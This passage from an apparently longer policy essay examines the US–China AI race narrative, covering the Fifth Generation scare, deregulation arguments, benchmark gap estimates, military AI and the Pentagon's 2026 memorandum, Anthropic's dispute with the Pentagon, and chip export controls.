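Governments went through an AI scare in the 1980s, before the current competition with China. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason and understand speech. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose the computer industry to Japan. The Pentagon's research agency responded by spending about $1 billion over ten years on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million for five years, and the European Community's ESPRIT programme had 1.5 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for its first five, with industry paying part of both. Japan spent about $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel computers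 but found hardly any customers, because ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away. The Americans didn't get the thinking machines they had planned either, though their programme advanced parallel computing and funded logistics software that the military used in the Gulf War. Alvey failed to revive the British computer industry, and ESPRIT did not close Europe's gap with the United States. Japan really was trying to build the machines its rivals feared, so Claim 1 was true, but Claim 2 was false because the machines gave Japan no advantage.

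### From AlphaGo to the Action Plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's Chinese business, later called these matches China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council presented AI mainly as a potential gain, writing of seizing a strategic opportunity and building a "first-mover advantage".

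Many Americans saw the plan as a threat. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. No such project has come to light. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *New Yorker* report that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

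In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Congress that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners warned that America's "technological predominance" was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. Their reference point was predominance, so even a tie with China would have counted as a loss. They asked for more federal research money, much higher Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making machines.

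American officials also concentrated on China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how their early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became a concern about China in particular. By January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed President Joe Biden's senior advisers had concluded that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". In November 2024, another congressional commission had proposed what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote as a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, seven years after Altman had attributed such a project to China.

 

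DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Within a week R1 had wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* (Turkel) recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and Trump called it a "wake-up call". The comparison is apt in a way Andreessen probably didn't intend. When Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, American officials wrongly inferred that it would soon have hundreds of missiles. R1 likewise proved that a Chinese company could build a good reasoning model,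 but revealed little about what the Chinese government wanted.

In July 2025 the White House said at the start of its AI Action Plan that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". This promised more than the country already had, whereas the 2021 commission had wanted to keep a lead. American officials have therefore defended the same race as a way both to avoid a loss and to make a gain.

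The Biden and Trump administrations drew opposite policies from the idea of an AI race with China. Biden's government restricted chip exports because it feared that China might reach AGI first. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which favours selling abroad. Both governments believed there was a race but disagreed about what winning meant, so the idea of a race can't explain either policy by itself.

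Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder. But in a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, they and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Prospect theory predicts that people will take the same gamble when they see restraint as a nearly certain loss.

### The argument against regulation

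Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before ChatGPT was released. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if their work on technologies such as facial recognition was restricted. His notes for the hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

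In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for catastrophic dangers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objections were that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the argument about China worked.

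OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI rules, which it said could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to pre-empt state laws on frontier models. That May, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

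Several states passed restrictions anyway. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws rely more on disclosure than SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose precautions were inadequate. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while continuing to warn about China, so a company can believe in the rivalry and still accept regulation.

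Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". The idea assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that a country which races ahead without safeguards ends up safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, studies of environmental rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and unregulated models could help terrorists make biological weapons whichever country built them.

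The shrinking gap is a good reason to doubt that moving faster creates a lasting lead. By the same reasoning, a Chinese lead wouldn't last either, so a rule that briefly put America behind would do limited harm. But this reasoning fails if AI can speed up AI research so much that a short lead keeps growing, the possibility that most worries people who want to race.

Environmental rules are only a rough guide to how far AI rules would set a country back, which depends on what the rules delay. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. A safety test that holds back each finished model for a month would reduce the lead to six months, and the lead would stay there if researchers kept working on the next model during the test. A rule that made research 10% slower would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in about six years. Opponents of regulation often treat rules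 that only delay releases as if they slowed research.

Americans who warn of losing to China also tend to assume that China doesn't regulate AI. David Sacks complained that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to the public to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Chinese regulators weakened the draft rules, partly to help their own industry, and the final rules focus more on political content than on catastrophes, but they still impose a burden that American companies don't face at home.

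### What China is trying to build

China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is the most comprehensive account of its national AI strategy, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is meant to spread AI through industry and public services, largely to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. A state-led attempt at AGI would probably require gathering the country's computing power into one project, and the government has not done this.

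Chinese leaders talk about competition in AI. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in AI's core technologies, and calling AI a "strategic technology" in 2025. But a government can want AI for national strength, as it wants steel or electricity, without trying to reach superintelligence first.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese labs against three American leaders. Claim 1 requires only one of the Chinese companies to succeed. But they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its share offering, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The largest Chinese figure is 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), which *The three main doctrines on the future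 of AI* attributes to a Bank of China announcement, but that money is for the whole AI and robotics industry.

Computing power is even more unequal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share is ambiguous evidence about its intentions. It looks nothing like an all-out race, but American export controls are part of the reason it is so low. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If they had more of both, they might make that bet.

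### How far behind Chinese models are

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap between Chinese and American models had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a smaller, more recent figure.

Other researchers take the scores of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and work out how long ago the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, had the same scores. This is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a separate result for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open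 models?* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made the most recent estimate in December 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | Chinese and American models, October 2026 | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
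| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Best open and closed models, December 2026 | About 3 months |

The percentages are hard to interpret. Two models can score within 3% of each other on an easy test and still differ greatly on harder work. *China Daily* is also a state-run newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, though American companies seeking subsidies have the same interest. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers can train on the questions. None of the figures includes models that American labs have built but not released, so the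 true gap may be wider.

The gap may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that it could be as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The benchmark study found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, so American alarm peaked at about the time Chinese models were closest.

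For claim 1, these figures mean that China will probably have models as good as today's best American ones within a year. In the basic calculation, *r* is close to 1 for that goal, but so is *q*, because American labs are already building as fast as they can and Chinese labs are still only months behind. An American lead affects who gets a capability first, and how long they have it before the other side does, far more than whether China gets it. If the Americans stopped, Chinese labs would have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to distil, so their progress might slow.

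### A fiction or a late starter

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the US and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors, but he found that almost everyone describing this one was American or connected to American organisations. Many of them stood to gain from investment or looser regulation. He doesn't deny that advanced AI might one day give its owner a lasting advantage, but he objects that people have treated China as already racing for it, and warns that acting on this belief could make it true.

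Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI" and become a formidable competitor. He wanted the United States to build a large lead first, so that it could give up part of that lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in chips, energy and data centres, which gives him a financial interest in the race but doesn't make his forecast wrong.

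Aschenbrenner was predicting what China would do once it saw what was at stake, so its restraint so far doesn't refute him. But his prediction doesn't justify treating China as if it were already racing. Rendall and colleagues also doubt his plan for using the American lead, which assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence or refuse American terms afterwards. The plan also requires an American government that would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that Trump's would.

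Other writers fall between these positions. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. A commentator on China's technology, published by the Lowy Institute, is also sceptical that the advantage would last.

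Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "race". China is competing in AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh would not dispute, but the evidence that its government is leading a sprint to superintelligence is weak. Rendall and colleagues look for the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race and don't find them, although China has reportedly told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A large secret computing project, or a sudden shift of state money from applications to frontier training, would be much stronger evidence for Aschenbrenner's view.

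### "The backward get beaten"

China has its own loss frame in the common saying *luohou jiu yao aida*, "the backward get beaten", which echoes a speech Stalin gave in 1931 to justify rapid industrialisation. In China it recalls the "century of humiliation", which began with the First Opium War in 1839, when Britain used better ships and guns to force the country to open its ports. Xi has used the saying too. It implies that technological weakness invites attack, so even a country in second place may feel unsafe.

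American officials usually measure their position against the lead they used to have. In August 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) estimated that China was about a year behind. If the gap is now three months, an American official who wants that lead back is nine months short, while a Chinese official who wants parity is three months short. The two shortfalls add up to twelve months at any gap between zero and twelve, so no gap in that range would feel safe to both governments, even if neither intended to attack the other.

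Werner worries that American talk of permanent dominance could persuade Chinese leaders that China faces another century of humiliation. They might then spend heavily on AI or steal American models. If they thought they couldn't catch up, they might try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips, or even by moving against Taiwan, where most of those chips are made.

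So far, fear of being backward has had a clearer effect on China's efforts to make its own chips than on its plans for AGI. The AI+ Initiative is cautious for a government that thinks it is losing, which is evidence against a simple link between loss framing and reckless decisions. But American language may already have weakened the position of people in China who argue for caution. The Action Plan came out a few days before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. At a meeting in the city, Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

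## Military AI and autonomous weapons

The argument that rivals will build a technology if we don't is most persuasive for weapons, because an army with worse weapons than its enemy can lose a war.

### The case against a ban

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) warned that America's technological lead was under threat and advised against a global treaty banning such weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that countries had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and that no one could verify a ban without inspecting the code inside foreign weapons, which states were unlikely to allow. The commission added that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly put pressure on countries that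 obey international law.

The last reason is claim 1, and the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for it. Nixon could give up germ weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them, because he had little use for them. Autonomous weapons could be useful in almost any battle, so a country that gave them up while its enemy cheated would lose more.

Yet the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence supported some pledges that it admitted nobody could verify. It wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. The commission thought these pledges could still be stabilising, since a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their nuclear forces has less reason to automate its own. The United States also wouldn't have to change its policy, which already required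 a human decision. The commission had been unsure whether China would agree, but in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, critics told the BBC that the commission's position could drive an "irresponsible" arms race. A reply in Just Security raises the narrower option of ruling out autonomous weapons that target people directly. The commission left room for limits on specific types of weapon if someone found a way to verify compliance.

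The commission answered claim 4 by saying that the United States tests its weapons carefully. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Russia, by contrast, had shown itself willing to deploy "risky and under-tested weapon systems".

### The talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but the talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a new treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but countries have not yet agreed on one.

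Russia says existing law is enough. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify, and it has not offered to stop developing them. The United States prefers voluntary standards. In late 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution that encouraged further work towards an agreement.

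Russia's position supports the commission's pessimism, although Russia openly opposes a treaty rather than making empty promises. China's position is harder to interpret. Its narrow definition may be a way to look cooperative without giving anything up, or it may be an opening offer. Nobody has found out which, because the United States has refused to negotiate a ban.

### What slow adoption costs in a war

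The best argument for speed comes from countries that are already fighting. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites estimates that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month to offset Russia's larger army. A Ukrainian official doesn't have to guess *r* or *L*, since Russian drones are already killing Ukrainians. Jamming can also make a drone design useless within months, so a ministry that takes two years to buy one may get an obsolete weapon. Jamming also favors autonomy, because a drone that steers itself to its target doesn't need a radio link to a pilot.

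Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall in *Move Fast and Scale* that the US defence secretary Robert Gates had to force through the rapid purchase of tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties among troops who rode in them were about 75% lower than in the older Humvees, so every month of delay led to more deaths.

Both examples support buying weapons quickly, but neither does much to justify skipping tests. Government auditors quoted by Hicks and Sherman say the vehicle programme succeeded partly because it used only proven technology. Ukrainian units find out within days whether a new drone works, which is a harsher test than most peacetime armies can arrange. A person still flies most of Ukraine's drones, so the drones' success is only indirect evidence for weapons that choose their own targets.

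### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an attempt to make the Pentagon move faster in peacetime. The plan was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones within two years, all "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Hicks said they would help overcome China's advantage in mass, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more forces." Her argument therefore relied on the fear of losing a Pacific war to a larger force, whether or not China built the same drones.

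China was the stated reason, but Hicks also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys things. Her adviser Joy Shanaberger first presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse", in which one urgent purchase would lead to wider reform. Officials had already identified more than 40 barriers to innovation. Since 2011 the Pentagon had operated for nearly five years in total under temporary budgets that largely froze spending. Hicks and Sherman thought the Chinese threat was real, and it also gave them a way to fix problems that predated it.

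The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of Replicator drones by the summer of 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. A former official who left that June said thousands more were on contract. Hicks and Sherman, who had left in January, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the programme met its goal. Responsible Statecraft cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting on glitches and problems integrating the systems. The Pentagon had reallocated or obtained $500 million for Replicator by 2024 and asked for another $500 million for 2025.

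The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). The group's budget was $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the government requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Requesting so much more money after Replicator missed its target looks like chasing losses, but a different administration made the request, and the war in Ukraine had meanwhile strengthened the case for drones.

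Money may not be the main constraint. Parts such as motors and circuit boards are in short supply, and removing safety rules would not produce more of them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reports that only three companies had completed their deliveries under a separate American drone programme in 2026. The first to finish delivered 2,400 drones, about a week's supply at Ukraine's estimated peak rate.

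Commentators in China called Replicator "a fantasy", and a year after its launch, state television's military channel broadcast a half-hour programme about the American "conspiracy". Hicks and Sherman took this to mean that Replicator had unsettled China. The reaction may be a sign of deterrence, or of the kind of alarm that leads a rival to build more, but a television programme is weak evidence for either.

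### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth also says that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, a statement Arbel and Tokson quote.

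This is claim 4, but Hegseth's sentence begins "We must accept", which turns it into an instruction. He doesn't estimate how likely either risk is or how much harm it would do. He also doesn't define alignment, or say whether the sentence covers a chatbot that drafts letters as well as software that helps to choose targets. The rest of the public text refers to "adversaries" without naming a country or estimating how fast one is moving. It requires monthly reports on the speed of deployment but none on accidents or on models that fail to follow their users' instructions. The memorandum has a classified annex, so officials may have made estimates in private. Hegseth writes that the United States already leads and must "stay ahead", so his reference point is the current lead, and in his terms a tie would be a loss.

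Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which can change their decisions. Suppose that testing delays a new system by two months, and that not having it if war breaks out in that time would do 100 points of harm. Skipping the tests adds an expected 5 points of harm from accidents, whether or not there is a war. Skipping them is then better only if the chance of war in those two months is above 5%, as it is for an army already at war. If the chance is 2%, the delay does an expected 2 points of harm, so it is better to test. An official who follows Hegseth's instruction will treat the 2% as 100% and skip the tests.

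One good reply is that soldiers need time to practise with a system before a war, and another is that a visibly stronger army may prevent one. The danger of war was also real. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* describes American forces using AI in a war later that year, with humans making the final decisions. But Iran was not a leading AI power, so American forces had less need to beat a rival's AI there than the memorandum implies.

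### Testing as an obstacle

The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

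This undermines the commission's 2021 case against a ban, which rested partly on the claim that American procedures would keep autonomous weapons safe and lawful. The commission had also warned that competition could push countries to field untested systems. The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the new board could apparently waive the extra reviews it requires. In the basic calculation, the commission relied on a low *d*, the chance that haste causes a disaster, but the memorandum removes some of the precautions that kept *d* low.

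Even well-established systems can fail badly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which can track and engage targets largely automatically, misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The commission argued that better target recognition could prevent such mistakes. It may be right, but only testing can show whether a particular system recognizes targets more accurately.

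A weapon developed in a hurry can also fail without hurting anyone. The commission noted that Russia had sent partly autonomous ground vehicles to Syria, where they performed poorly. Such a weapon gives an army no advantage to weigh against its risks, so the argument fails at claim 3 and there is no need to consider claim 4.

### Anthropic's refusal

The memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, says that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to drop the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told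 every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a "supply chain risk". Defence contractors faced a ban on any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection about *d* that could stop applying as models improve. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, however reliable the models are. The argument about foreign rivals also supports surveillance less than it supports weapons, since mass surveillance of Americans does little to stop China from building weapons.

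The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does. The Pentagon reasonably worried that a supplier that can forbid some uses might interfere with an operation at a bad moment. Anthropic could reply that a written limit would hardly restrict a customer that never plans to cross it.

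For Anthropic, the rival was now another supplier. Hegseth had already announced plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano note, and the Pentagon was seeking terms from other companies. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. The employees were trying to lower *r*. If every leading company refused, the Pentagon would have to negotiate, but a company that expects the others to accept has little to gain by refusing.

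Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. Altman said the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. But it also allowed all lawful uses, so its protection depended heavily on existing law. Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't leave the Pentagon without a supplier. The refusal may have made the two limits harder for OpenAI to ignore, though OpenAI might have asked for them anyway.

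Anthropic justifies building frontier models by arguing that a less careful company would otherwise take its place. It could have accepted the terms for the same reason, but it refused, even though it had good reason to think *r* was close to 1. Glover's scientist faces the same choice, but Anthropic could afford to refuse on principle more easily than most. It completed the largest share offering ever in November despite the refusal.

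The courts have split. In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidentiary record "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

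Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. The ruling gives him the authority to judge claim 4 for the Pentagon, but it doesn't establish that he judged it well. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

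## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it was urging the government to keep American chips out of China. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, wanted to sell more of them there. Both companies warned that the United States would lose its lead if it made the wrong decision, but they meant different leads.

### Two leads to lose

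In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, it might put more talent and money into military uses and take the lead in everything, not only AI. If China didn't get them, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while, and might make their lead permanent by using it to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

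Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) updates the argument with two scenarios. In one, the government tightens the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, which lets Beijing automate repression and sell its systems around the world. The paper warns that the American advantage "will be lost if it is given directly to our competitors".

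In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, Amodei said he wanted a US lead to allow time for making AI systems safe. If export controls put the United States two years ahead, it could spend six months of that on the safety of its own systems. A country can also stay ahead by speeding up, but that leaves less time to be careful. In terms of the basic calculation, he hoped controls would reduce the rival's chances without the haste that raises *d*.

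Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues from his company's position in the chip market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected home market. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued in July 2025 that selling China older American chips would deprive Huawei of the sales it needed to grow and compete abroad. This fits Sacks's definition of winning as a world that runs on American technology.

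Huang applies the "our rivals will" argument to sales, claiming that if Nvidia doesn't sell AI chips to China, Huawei will. For Amodei, the rivals are the Chinese labs that would use the chips and the government that controls those labs.

| | For controls | For sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead at risk | Computing power and better models | Customers, and software written for American chips |
| Claim 1 | Chinese labs will build powerful AI if they can get enough chips | Huawei will supply Chinese labs if Nvidia doesn't |
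| Claim 2 | Beijing would use the AI for repression and war | Huawei would use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad |
| Claim 3 | Withholding chips slows the labs down | Selling chips takes customers away from Huawei |
| Claim 4 | Lost sales and a stronger Huawei would do less harm than Chinese parity in AI | Older chips would do less harm than a dominant Huawei |

A person could accept both versions of the first two claims. The conflict is over the last two, because the same shipment might help a Chinese lab and take a customer from Huawei. Each company's position also suits its business. Nvidia would profit from the sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and needs the same kind of chips.

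### What the government has allowed

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, describes the measures as covering advanced computing and chip manufacturing. The stated aim was to keep the technology out of Chinese weapons and military supercomputers. Nvidia then designed chips just within the limits, which the government later tightened.

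| Nvidia chip | How it differs | Treatment of sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | The standard American AI chip in early 2025 | Controlled since its release |
| H800 | An H100 with slower connections between chips | Allowed in 2022, controlled from October 2023 |
| H20 | Poor for training models, good for running them | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
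| Blackwell | The generation after the H200 | Not approved; Congress may ban it by law |

When the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, gives a broader reason in The Cairo Review, writing that supporters of controls saw the H20 as the last bottleneck because reasoning models and AI agents need a lot of computing power after training as well as during it. In July the government reversed the decision, and in August Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Besides making the argument about Huawei, officials linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

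In December 2025, Trump went further by allowing Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review.

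The conditions show which losses officials were trying to avoid. According to the Federal Register, sellers must show that the exports won't delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive. If Americans bought 100,000 of a chip, China could buy 50,000, or a third of the combined total. A policy meant to keep American labs years ahead would need a far tighter cap.

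In 2026 the government turned to Chinese companies' use of chips outside China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance issued on 31 May, which confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need licences too. But renting time on somebody else's chips remained a way round the controls. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives closing that route as the reason for a new rule in November. (The release calls AI "super intelligence", including the systems that already exist.)

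The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s across all the sites an operator has linked together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

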